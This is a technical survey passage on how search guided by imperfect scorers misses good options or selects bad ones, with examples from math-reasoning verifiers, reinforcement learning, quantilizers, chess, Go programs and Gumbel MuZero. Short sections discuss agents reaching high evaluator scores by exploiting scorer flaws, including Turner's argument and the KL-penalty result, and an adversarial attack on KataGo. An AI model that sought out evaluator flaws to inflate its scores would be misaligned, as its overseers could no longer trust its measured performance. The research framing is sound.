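A search over several steps repeats the selection at every step. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes searches guided by a process reward model (PRM), a verifier that scores unfinished solutions. The paper calls an unfinished solution *viable* if it can still lead to the right answer.

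They assume that each score is the sum of the true value, a bias of limited size and a random error. The random errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ for every candidate at a given step. Suppose that a step has g viable candidates and n non-viable ones, and that the search keeps only the top scorer. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one once bias is included but before random error. The theorem states that, for any number λ, the search picks a non-viable candidate with a probability of at least

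Φ(λ/σ)^g × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^n]

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x.

The proof uses a threshold set λ above the highest score any viable candidate would have without random error. The expression on the left is the probability that no viable candidate's error exceeds λ, so that all of them score at or below the threshold. The expression in brackets is a lower bound on the probability that at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. When both happen, a non-viable candidate has the top score.

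This bound is well below the actual failure rates in the table above, which assumes one good option, a lead of 1 and a σ of 0.5. With the most favorable λ, the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at least 15% against 9 rivals and 45% against 99, while the actual rates are 33% and 68%.

A weak generator hurts selection in two ways in this formula. It supplies fewer viable candidates that could score high by chance, and more non-viable ones that could. Sampling more candidates makes a viable one more likely to appear but also adds non-viable ones that could outscore it, so a larger candidate set does not necessarily help.

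Longer solutions are riskier because the risks at each step compound, as with the 20-step plans in the previous section. According to the paper's abstract, non-viable solutions are more likely to receive inflated scores at greater depth, but the proofs don't show this. They assume that the random error and the limit on bias never grow with depth, on the grounds that later steps are easier to judge, so the added risk comes entirely from having more steps.

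Keeping several candidates at each step makes failure less likely. The number kept is called the *beam width*. A beam of width w loses all viable candidates only if at least w non-viable ones outscore every viable one. In the example with 99 rivals, a beam of five keeps the good option about 62% of the time, versus 32% for a beam of one. This assumes that the scoring errors are independent. If five candidates are slight variations on the same wrong idea, one scoring error can promote all five.

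Joo and Klabjan designed their selection rule, *maximin search*, for this kind of shared error. It keeps the m candidates that maximize

(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1, the sum counts each pair in both orders and each candidate with itself, and B reflects how wrong the scorer might be. If the scorer's errors vary smoothly, so that similar candidates get similar errors, and B limits their size, the subtracted amount is exactly the largest total error that the chosen set could have. The rule therefore picks the set with the best guaranteed total.

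Suppose the rule keeps two candidates and B is 0.5. Two nearly identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated third scores 0.70. The similar pair has a total of 1.78 and a penalty of 0.5 × √4 = 1, which leaves 0.78. The first and third have a total of 1.60 and a penalty of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, which leaves 0.89, so the rule keeps that pair. If the agent keeps only one candidate, the penalty is the same for all of them, so the rule has no effect.

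Joo and Klabjan tested the rule on math problems with two small language models and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. They report an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, but the accuracies they list give smaller averages, from about 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget. Most of the gain comes from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an improvement of almost 90%. On the larger sets, accuracy rose by an average of 1.0 percentage points for grade-school problems and 2.75 points for harder ones.

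The paper also reports that maximin search beat the other methods in 14 of 16 comparisons, but four of those 14 were ties. The evidence that it resists noise better is more striking, though it comes from only 100 problems. Adding a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores reduced accuracy by 12.7% for the ordinary search and 1.4% for maximin search. The maximin rule adds only about 0.3% to the running time, so it may be worth using even if the typical gain is a point or two.

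### Unfamiliar actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the curse can affect training. Many such agents estimate each action's long-run value. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent moves each estimate toward the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the next available actions, usually reduced slightly by a discount factor. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update carries the error into the estimate for the previous step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a selection error that adds 0.5 at every step can eventually inflate the estimates by almost 50.

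An agent that learns only from a fixed record of past behavior cannot correct an inflated estimate by trying the action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) found that a network can give unrealistic values to actions missing from the record, and that picking the action with the highest value then favors those actions. The paper calls this *extrapolation error*. Its remedy is to train another model to propose actions similar to those in the record and let the agent choose only among these. This added screen is meant to prevent bad picks, but it also leaves out good actions that nobody had tried.

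A lookup can also select a poor action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2015) describes an agent that chooses from a very large set of actions. The agent first produces a point in a continuous space, which may not correspond to any real action, and then looks up the several real actions nearest to it. It uses a learned value estimate to choose among them, because an action close to a good point can still be bad, just as two shell commands that differ by one character can have very different effects.

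If each neighbor had an independent 20% chance of being a very poor action, a lookup of five neighbors would return only very poor ones about 0.03% of the time, compared with 20% for a lookup of one. The agent benefits only if its value estimate ranks the very poor actions below the others. Each extra neighbor is also another action that the estimate might overrate, so choosing the number of neighbors involves the same trade-off as choosing N.

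### More cautious ways to choose

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand and adjusts unreliable estimates more strongly. Suppose options are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Option A scores 10 with a standard error of 1, and option B scores 12 with a standard error of 3. The corrected values are 9.0 for A and about 7.2 for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower score.

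If every score is equally reliable and the options had equal prospects beforehand, the correction shrinks all the estimates in proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The agent has more realistic expectations but makes the same choice. The correction can help it avoid bad picks only if it knows which of its scores are unreliable, and it doesn't know this about scores affected by a blind spot.

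A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the damage without that knowledge. A 1% quantilizer ranks actions by score and takes the highest-ranked ones until they make up 1% of the policy's total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their priors. This makes an action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the policy. In general, for a fraction q,

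expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the policy) / q

Suppose the policy on its own would delete a vital database once in a million actions. A 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000 actions, even if the scorer gave deletion the highest possible score. With that score, an agent that always takes the top-scoring action of all those available would delete the database every time.

Best-of-100 has the same limit of once in 10,000, because it too can make an action at most 100 times as likely. Small samples therefore offer some protection that an exhaustive search does not.

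The guarantee depends on the policy already being safe. If the policy causes the harm in 1% of its actions, the bound for a 1% quantilizer is 100%, which is no protection. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that makes 10,000 decisions could still be expected to delete one database. The same limit that makes rare disasters unlikely makes rare good actions unlikely too, so the omissions described in the previous section become more likely. If the one action that would save the situation has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, a 1% quantilizer takes it at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect scorer.

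Other methods subtract a penalty for departing from the policy, and the form of the penalty matters a great deal. The most common penalty is the KL divergence, which is d² in Gao and colleagues' formula. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy under this rule multiplies each prior by e raised to the score. If the scorer mistakenly rates an action with a prior of one in a million 100 points above everything else, the agent takes that action almost every time, because the factor of e¹⁰⁰ far outweighs the small prior. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can reach arbitrarily high scores while its KL penalty stays close to zero and its true performance is no better than before.

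Huang and colleagues use a chi-squared penalty, which multiplies each action's prior probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold. The freak action's factor is then about 100, so its probability is about 1 in 10,000. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N candidates, calculates the threshold from their scores, and accepts candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. They prove that, with a well-chosen penalty weight, the algorithm's shortfall is within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. This guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

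In their experiments, the benefit depended on which reward model scored the candidates. With 8,192 candidates per question and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N made a small language model 5.6% less accurate on grade-school math than if it had simply answered, while InferenceTimePessimism left its accuracy about the same. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12–13%, with best-of-N slightly ahead. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also tuned InferenceTimePessimism's penalty weight for each comparison, while best-of-N used a fixed number of candidates.

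### Should an agent look for the highest-rated plan at all?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against designing agents that search for the plan their evaluator rates highest. No evaluator is right about every possible plan. In a large enough set of plans, some will get a very high rating because they exploit a flaw in the evaluator, and searching for the highest rating means searching for those plans. A more powerful search makes the problem worse. Turner concluded that designers should build agents that don't conduct such a search, rather than try to build an evaluator that can withstand it.

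He compared this with how people pursue things they care about. Someone who wants to be healthy thinks of a few ways to get healthier and compares them. They do not search all possible plans for the one that would most strongly convince them that it is healthy, and they would have no reason to want a plan that seemed healthy only because it fooled them.

One response to Turner's criticism of unrestricted search is that a capable agent would foresee the problem. Before searching, it could consider whether an unrestricted search for the top rating usually ends in a plan that fools its evaluator. If it concluded that it does, it would expect a poor result and choose a different method. This response accepts the criticism but makes it less of an obstacle for agents that can reason about their own decision-making. It is little help for present screening programs, which are coded to take the options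 with the top k scores, and an agent may also misjudge how easily its evaluator can be fooled.

Another objection is that the contrast is one of degree. An agent that thinks of three plans and picks the most promising also relies on an evaluation that could be wrong. It is safer because it compares only a few familiar plans, which it can judge fairly well. In Huang and colleagues' bound, the damage from scoring errors grows with √N, where N is the number of candidates, so it is limited for three ordinary plans and can become severe for millions of strange ones. On this view, Turner's argument is strongest for agents that search very widely with an evaluator that has seen only ordinary plans.

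But thinking only of familiar plans is also a screen. People working on Zhang and colleagues' train-yard puzzles searched roughly this way, and many never found the push that would have solved the problem.

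## What have game-playing programs missed, and which repairs worked?

Programs for chess, Othello and Go have lost games from winning positions either because they never examined the decisive move or because they examined it and misjudged where it led. These two faults are easier to tell apart in games than elsewhere, because the rules are exact and anyone can set up the position again and search it longer.

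### Chess: when passing would be better than moving

A chess program that uses *alpha-beta search* looks ahead by assuming that each side will choose its best move. At every position it keeps an upper bound, β. If the side to move can get more than β, the opponent has a better option earlier in the line and will avoid the position, so the program stops examining it. This is called a cutoff.

*Null-move pruning* aims to get cutoffs with less searching. The program lets the side to move pass, which chess forbids, and searches the opponent's replies less deeply than usual. If the side that passed still scores above β, the program drops the position without trying any legal moves. With well-ordered moves, alpha-beta examines roughly b^(d/2) positions, where b is the number of moves per position and d is the search depth in moves. At 35 moves per position, a search two moves shallower therefore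 examines about one thirty-fifth as many positions.

The method assumes that doing nothing is never the best choice, as *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) puts it. When this holds, the value after a pass is a lower bound on the value of the best legal move. The assumption fails in *zugzwang*, a position where any move harms the side to move.

Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. Whoever has to move must step away and lose the pawn and the game. Suppose it is White's turn. If White could pass, Black would have to step away, so the null-move search wrongly returns a win for White, and the program records it. The program may then pick a bad move that leads to this position when it plays White, or reject a good move that leads to it when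 it plays Black.

*Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) proposes a repair that takes a few lines of code. When the null-move search indicates a cutoff, the program searches the legal moves to a reduced depth instead of stopping. If that search contradicts the cutoff, the position is probably a zugzwang, and the program searches it again to get the correct result. In the paper's experiments, this version built smaller search trees on average than standard null-move pruning and was tactically stronger. It detected most zugzwangs, though a shallow check can still miss one whose harm appears only many moves later.

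Zugzwang plays a bigger role in Othello than in some other games, so Othello programs either don't use null-move pruning or use it differently, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games.

Michael Buro's *ProbCut*, which he introduced for Othello in 1995, relies on a measurement instead. The programmer first searches many positions both shallowly and deeply, then fits a line that predicts the deep result from the shallow one:

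deep value ≈ a × shallow value + b

The fit also gives σ, the standard deviation of the prediction errors. During a game, the program prunes a position only if the predicted deep value exceeds β by at least a chosen number of standard deviations. Suppose a is 1, b is 0, σ is 4 points, β is 10 and the required margin is 1.5 standard deviations. The program then prunes only if the shallow search returns at least 16. If the errors follow a bell curve, the deep search would return a value below β about 7% of the time for a position exactly at the margin, and less often for positions above it.

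A stricter margin lowers the risk but saves less work. However, the 7% is an average over positions like those used for the fit, so the risk could be much higher for one rare kind of position.

### Traps for programs that average

*Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind AlphaGo, runs many simulated lines of play and scores each move by the average result of the simulations that pass through it. In chess, a move can look good in nearly every simulation and still lose by force to one precise reply. In 2010, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman pointed to such *trap states* as a reason sampling-based search struggled in chess.

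The difficulty comes from the averaging. Suppose a move allows 30 replies, one of which wins for the opponent (a value of −1), while the other 29 leave a small advantage of 0.2. The move's true value is −1, because a competent opponent will find the winning reply. If the first 1,000 simulations spread evenly over the replies, the average is 0.16, and the move looks better than a safe alternative worth 0.1. Even if the search then finds the winning reply and follows it every time, it needs 55 more simulations to bring the average below 0.1 and about 1,300 to bring it to −0.5. Alpha-beta search uses the value of the opponent's best reply instead of the average, so it would lower the move's value to −1 at once.

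Averaging does help when evaluations are noisy, because a single outlier cannot decide a move's score. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo play the move its search had visited most, not the one with the highest average, because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers. This kind of search can also work in chess, despite the traps. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, used it with a stronger network and beat the best chess programs of its time.

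### How a low prior delays a move

AlphaGo's rule for choosing which move to simulate next, which the first section described in words, is called *PUCT*. It picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. The second term, the bonus, grows only with the square root of N.

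Suppose the leading move's total is 0.3 higher than the value the program assumes for an untried move. On AlphaGo's scale, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, this is 15 percentage points of winning chance. The untried move gets its first visit when c × P × √N exceeds 0.3, so when

N > (0.3 / (c × P))²

| Prior | First visit, c = 1.5 | Tenth visit, c = 1.5 | First visit, c = 5 |
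|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 400 | at once |
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | 4 million | 3,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 400 million | 360,000 |

Each entry counts visits to the position as a whole. Dividing the prior by ten multiplies the number of visits required by 100. The third column assumes that the move still looks 0.3 worse after its first nine visits, as a sacrifice might if its benefit appears only several moves later. A constant of 5, which Silver and colleagues published for AlphaGo, considerably reduces the number of visits required but also uses more simulations on moves that aren't worth searching.

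The value assumed for an untried move matters too. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), a framework for training programs of this family, uses different defaults for board games and Atari video games. In board games, it adds up the values of the moves already tried and divides by one more than their number, so that the search does not have to try every move. If three tried moves have values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an untried one starts at 0.375. In Atari games it uses the plain average, here 0.5. The untried move starts 0.225 below the leading move under the board-game rule and 0.1 below it under the Atari rule, so its first visit takes about five times as many simulations under the board-game rule.

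Some programs drop low-prior moves altogether. *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (Yamashita, 2017), a mailing-list discussion among Go programmers, opens with a report on HiraBot, which searches only its policy network's top eight moves at the current position and the top four at later ones. Searching six moves deep, HiraBot won 520 of 540 games against a player that always made the network's first-choice move without searching. Searching even a very short list of moves can therefore make a program much stronger on average.

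Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, replied that heavy pruning by the policy network had left his program with "big tactical holes". Leela used a soft rule like PUCT, but in practice it did not search moves with a prior below 0.1%, and he regularly saw positions where such a move won.

Pascutto posted one of them. Leela's network gave 94.46% to its first choice for White, while the fourth and all lower choices together got 0.03%. The fourth choice, O16, won immediately. Under the table's assumptions, with c at 1.5, the search would first try such a move only after more than 440,000 visits. Pascutto then played the network's first choice for White and asked Leela to move for Black. The network put 99.9% on a single reply, and Leela resigned. Black could have won by half a point, again by playing at O16.

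### Moves 37 and 78

The two most famous moves in computer Go come from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, which AlphaGo won 4–1. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played for both AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth, which Lee won. These figures are presumably priors from the policy network, which in the published version of AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves.

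Move 37 shows that a search can overcome a low prior. The number of visits needed before the search tries such a move grows with the square of how much worse the move looks than the leader. With an exploration constant of 5, a search first tries a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after about 360,000 visits if the move seems 0.3 worse than the leader, but after only 3,600 if it seems 0.03 worse.

Pascutto's attempt suggests that the gap was small. His network gave move 37 a prior of about 1 in 84,000. After 1.36 million visits to its leading move and only 421 to move 37, Leela estimated the winning chances at 53.2% for the leading move and 52.7% for move 37. Ingo Althöfer, another participant in the discussion, ran the program Crazy Stone on the position 20 times, and it chose move 37 three times. Neither program is AlphaGo, and nobody in the discussion knew how much of AlphaGo's success came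 from computing power and how much from a better network.

People usually say AlphaGo lost because it had not foreseen a move as unlikely as move 78. This can explain what happened before that move. When AlphaGo was choosing move 77, its search would have run few simulations of that reply, so it may have overrated its position and played a move that led to trouble.

The low prior of Lee's move is a poor explanation for what happened afterwards. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo searched from the resulting position, and the PUCT formula for the replies does not include the prior of the move that led there. A low prior could still have one lasting effect, because AlphaGo keeps the part of its search tree that follows from the move actually played. That part contains much less analysis after an unexpected move than after an expected one.

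That missing head start probably doesn't explain the loss. A participant in a forum discussion of the game posted a chart of the playing times, showing that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to reply. The same participant quoted a tweet from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, saying that the mistake was on move 79 and that AlphaGo realized it only around move 87. If this is right, AlphaGo's estimate stayed too high through four of its own turns, each with a fresh search.

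Two explanations remain. The policy network may have given the correct reply a low prior as well, which would be a second omission, or AlphaGo may have examined that reply and misjudged the resulting positions. On the forum, Solomon argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that L10 would have been a stronger reply than AlphaGo's K10, and another poster reported that a professional commentator had missed L10 too. Deciding between the explanations would require the priors and values that AlphaGo computed at move 79. Hideki Kato, a programmer in the mailing-list discussion, recalled a talk in which Hassabis described using "adversarial learning" after the match to fill gaps in the policy network, including the one behind move 78. This second-hand report suggests that DeepMind saw the priors as at least part of the problem.

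### Misjudged positions

Playing a move on the board forces the program to evaluate the resulting position. If the evaluation soon becomes accurate, the program had failed to consider the move. If the evaluation stays wrong, the program is misjudging the position, and making it consider more moves may not help.

David Wu, who later wrote the Go program KataGo, traced a misjudgment of this kind in Leela. At the time, Leela evaluated positions partly with a value network and partly with *playouts*, quick semi-random continuations to the end of the game. In a game that Black had clearly won, the playouts gave White about a 60% chance of winning. Wu added stones to the board to settle one local fight at a time, and White's estimated chance fell in steps to 10%. In the playouts, Black had been filling in its own space until its stones died, which gave White's captured group room to live. When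 Wu prevented this, the estimate fell to 3%. He concluded that the playouts allowed suicide moves, which Leela's interface forbids. Running more playouts would have reduced the random noise in the estimate but not this error.

Wu then adjusted the position until the value network was wrong instead. It gave White a 90% chance of winning, while the playouts gave 3–10%. He suggested that the network was blending outcomes. For example, if a large white group has a 20% chance of surviving, and White wins by 80 points if it survives but loses by 5 if it dies, then White is 12 points ahead on average but wins only 20% of the time.

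AlphaGo's value network and its playouts made mistakes in different positions, which is a reason to use both. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, the version that averaged the two had a rating of 2,890, compared with 2,416 for playouts alone and 2,177 for the value network alone. On that scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

Later programs were far stronger but still made misjudgments that an opponent could exploit. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won without playing Go well. In its best-known form, the attack leads KataGo to treat a large ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe until it is too late to save them. Human players learned to use this attack without a computer's help. Later defences, including further training against the attack, stopped known versions of it, but newly trained attackers won again.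 The threat to the group builds up visibly over many moves and does not depend on an unlikely one, so having KataGo consider more candidate moves would not fix the main fault, which is misjudging whether the group is safe.

### Making the search wider

Setting a minimum prior is the obvious way to make a program examine moves it would otherwise skip, but it did not work when Pascutto tried it in Go. One reason is that a minimum of 0.1% for each of 250 legal moves would take up a quarter of the total probability, and most of those moves are bad at every position in the tree. Narrow priors also improve play. When Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaGo's policy network with a simpler source of priors, its rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077.

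*Progressive widening* spreads the computation over time by starting with a few top-ranked moves and admitting more as visits to the position accumulate. The delay depends on a move's rank instead of the size of its prior, which makes a great difference when the network is overconfident. If the search had admitted √N moves after N visits, for example, O16, Leela's fourth choice, would have entered after only 16 visits. Move 37, which Pascutto's network ranked about 62nd, would have entered after about 3,800.

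With unlimited visits, progressive widening eventually lets in every move the program can list. But a new move must also be visited, and it won't be if the selection rule still multiplies its bonus by a tiny prior. The method also assumes that the ranking is roughly right, since a good move ranked last out of 362 would not enter until about 131,000 visits. AlphaGo did not use progressive widening. Hubert and colleagues mention it as a possible addition to their program when simulations far outnumber samples, but did not test it.

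Other programs widen the search mainly during training. MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position, so the search sometimes reconsiders even moves with a low prior. KataGo supplements such noise with *forced playouts*. Once a move at the current position has had one visit, the search must give it a minimum number of visits, which grows with the square root of the product of its prior and the total visits. This helps a surprising move that would otherwise be abandoned after one unpromising visit, but it doesn't help a move that never gets a first visit. Before training its network on the results, KataGo removes forced visits that proved unhelpful, so the extra exploration doesn't teach the network to prefer bad moves.

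### Correcting for a random sample

A robot arm can move to infinitely many positions, so its program can't list every action and give each a prior. Hubert and colleagues' Sampled MuZero draws a fixed number of actions from a policy and searches only those. As the first section described, 50 samples were nearly enough in Go. But the sampling favors actions with high priors, and PUCT then favors them again.

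Their correction multiplies each action's prior by the action's share of the draws and divides the result by the probability of drawing that action. When the program draws from the policy itself, the corrected prior is the action's share of the draws. Suppose the policy gives one action 50% and 50 others 1% each, and ten draws return the first action five times and five of the others once each. Without the correction, each of those five enters the search with a prior of 1%. With it, each has 10%, so together they carry the 50% that the policy spread over all 50 rare actions. Under the PUCT rule, the search can then first visit each of the five up to 100 times sooner.

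Hubert and colleagues prove that if every relevant action has some chance of being sampled, the result approaches that of a search over all actions as the number of samples grows. The variance of their estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, but it is larger when good actions are seldom drawn, because the formula divides by the probability of drawing them. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about one rare action when only 50 samples are drawn, and the search never visits an action missing from the sample.

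The correction made learning much more robust on simulated robot tasks, and the program learned some tasks with many joints from as few as five samples per decision. In these tasks, a slightly different joint angle usually has a similar effect, so the samples may include a close substitute even when they miss the best action. Go is less forgiving, because a move one point away from the best one can be worthless.

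### Sampling without replacement

MuZero and AlphaZero also have a weakness when they run few simulations. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that neither is guaranteed to improve on its policy network unless it evaluates every action at the current position. Both usually run about 800 simulations per move in board games. Gumbel MuZero and Gumbel AlphaZero guarantee improvement with far fewer.

The program first adds an independent random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's prior and keeps the k actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing k actions from the policy without replacement, so no draw repeats an action. Suppose one action has a prior of 90% and ten others have 1% each. Five ordinary draws include a given one of the ten only about 5% of the time. Five draws without replacement almost always take the favorite and four of the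 ten, which raises that chance to about 40%.

The program then divides its simulations by *sequential halving*. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations, it can run four rounds of 16 simulations each:

| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |

After each round, it discards the lower-scoring half of the actions. An action's score is the sum from the first step plus a bonus that rises with the action's estimated value.

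This cannot make the policy worse if the values are exact. The action with the highest sum before any bonus is added is an ordinary draw from the policy. Another action can overtake it only if that action has a larger bonus, and therefore a higher value. So the final choice is always at least as good as the original draw.

The guarantee compares the choice with the policy, not with the best available action, so if the policy is poor, a slightly better choice satisfies it. The guarantee also depends on accurate values, and in the example above the program discards half its candidates after one simulation each. It may discard a sacrifice in the first round if the benefit comes six moves later. Sampling without replacement helps most when a few actions have most of the probability and there are few alternatives. A move ranked below 60 others is still unlikely to be among 16 candidates.

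Gumbel MuZero also changes what the network learns from a search. AlphaZero trains its policy to match the search's visit counts, so a move with no visits gets a target of zero. The move's prior then tends to fall, which makes later searches even less likely to visit it. Gumbel MuZero instead builds its target from estimated values, using the value network's estimate for moves it did not visit. A move skipped in one search is therefore less likely to keep being skipped.

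Wu and colleagues report that the Gumbel programs matched AlphaZero and MuZero in board games and Atari games, and performed well with as few as two simulations per move. More search still helped. In their own experiments on small-board Go and Othello, they compared a fixed number of simulations per move with a schedule that used the same total amount of search but did most of it late in training. In one setting, the fixed version used 16 simulations in all 300 rounds of training, while the schedule used two for the first 178 rounds and rose to 200 for the last ten. Schedules of this kind produced significantly stronger players in both games.

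### Continuous control

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) applies these ideas to simulated robots. Earlier search programs for such tasks usually drew candidates from a bell curve for each joint, then trained the curve on the winning candidate. The paper shows that this tends to widen the curve. When value rises steadily in one direction, the best of eight candidates lies far from the center in that direction, at a squared distance averaging about 2.4 times the variance. Training makes such distant actions more likely partly by widening the curve, which later produces jerky movements.

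The new method divides each joint's range into 31 settings and learns a probability for each. A body with 21 joints has about 2 × 10^31 possible combinations. To avoid listing them all, the program uses the Gumbel method to draw eight distinct settings for each joint and ranks them. The first candidate combines every joint's first-ranked setting, the second combines the second-ranked ones, and so on. The program searches over these eight candidates, raises the probability of settings near the winner's, and then runs a second search over the winner and seven newly drawn candidates.

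Keeping the winner ensures that the best estimated value among the candidates never falls from one round to the next, provided the scoring function stays the same. The paper states that this does not guarantee a better policy, since value estimates change and can be wrong. Limiting the number of settings also loses only a bounded amount of value. If an action's value changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for a 21-joint body whose joints range from −1 to 1, the grid combination nearest to any action is worth at most 0.15 × L less than that action. This bound applies to the best combination on the grid, which the program may never generate. That is a particular risk when joints must move together in an unusual way, because the program draws each joint's settings separately.

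The comparison between the new method and a bell-curve policy on three humanoid tasks is fairly clean, because both used the same network, candidates, simulations and rounds. The new method scored 139 to 150 points higher, out of a maximum of 1,000. On a harder set of 14 tasks, it was much better at running than most rivals but fell behind on other tasks. On the harder sitting task, it scored 427, while a method that does no search when it acts scored 885. The researchers could not attribute these failures to a single cause.

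The search scored lower when it examined fewer options. With eight candidates and 16 simulations per round, the average humanoid score was 728. It fell to 594 when the researchers halved both numbers and to 297 when they halved them again. More rounds did not always help. On the 14-task set, where 0 is random play and 1 is success, two rounds scored 0.743, compared with 0.667 for one and 0.689 for four. Each figure comes from only three training runs, but the researchers suggest that too many rounds may concentrate the candidates and limit exploration.

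## Does scoring candidate steps help or harm language-model agents?

A language model can work through a problem in steps while a verifier scores the options at each step. Whether this helps depends mostly on how well the verifier judges the options and whether the user needs one good result or many different attempts. In a study of math problems, small verifiers made a single solution more likely to be right, but when the model could write 32 solutions, it solved more problems without the verifiers. In experiments from 2026, choosing among up to nine candidate actions usually made agents somewhat more successful. The gain was largest when a much stronger model did the choosing, but screening this way takes a lot of compute.

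### Searching step by step or starting over

The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is *repeated sampling*, where the model writes several complete solutions independently. *Step-level beam search* instead selects among unfinished solutions. At each step, the verifier scores K candidate continuations, the program keeps the best b, and the model writes K/b continuations of each one kept. With K = 32 and b = 4, for example, the program keeps four of 32 unfinished solutions and the model writes eight continuations of each. This repeats until the program has four finished solutions.

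*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, wrote the solutions. The researchers trained two kinds of verifier from the same models. An *outcome value model* estimates the probability that an unfinished solution will reach the right answer, and a *process reward model* predicts whether its steps are correct.

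They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right, and compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions. This comparison favors the search, which generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept. The search therefore produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling, and it also had to run the verifier.

### Early gains that turn into losses

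With a single solution on GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model had coverage more than 20 percentage points higher than repeated sampling. But repeated sampling improved faster as the number of solutions grew. It was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it caught up with search guided by an outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

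The losses were larger on harder problems. The table shows how many points of coverage the search gained or lost relative to repeated sampling, with DeepSeekMath 7B:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
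| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

In the last two rows, neither the generator nor the verifier had trained on problems at the test's level. This increased the losses at 32 solutions by 6.5 to 9 points with the value model but by only 1 to 2 points with the process model. The process model's training data was noisy and lacked labels for some steps. Yu and colleagues suspect this weakened the model, which may explain why it did badly throughout.

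A simple model shows how the same verifier can both help and harm. Suppose a fifth of the first steps written for any problem are good and always lead to the right answer, while the rest are bad and never do. The verifier scores every good first step above every bad one on 60% of problems and does the opposite on the other 40%. The search draws eight first steps for each one it keeps.

| Finished solutions | Coverage of repeated sampling | Coverage of search |
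|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 8 | 83% | 60% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 60% |

With repeated sampling, each attempt is another chance to solve the problem. The search stops improving at 60% because, on the other problems, it discards the good steps no matter how many it draws.

Coverage is the right measure when something can check the finished solutions, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a program. Someone who wants a single answer to a math problem must also choose among the 32 solutions, and may choose a wrong one. The study therefore doesn't show that repeated sampling gives better final answers. With only one solution, coverage is the same as accuracy, and in that case the verifiers helped at every level.

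The result also comes from models released in 2023 and early 2024. Yu and colleagues did not test larger verifiers or more training data, though they think either could reduce the losses.

### What the verifiers discarded

Yu and colleagues studied why searches failed when a value model chose which 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. They completed each candidate several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, depending on the model and problem set, the search had at least one candidate that could, but kept none of them (a selection failure). The rest were generation failures, where the search had no such candidate to keep. They expected process reward models to have a similar number of generation failures but did not run the same analysis on them.

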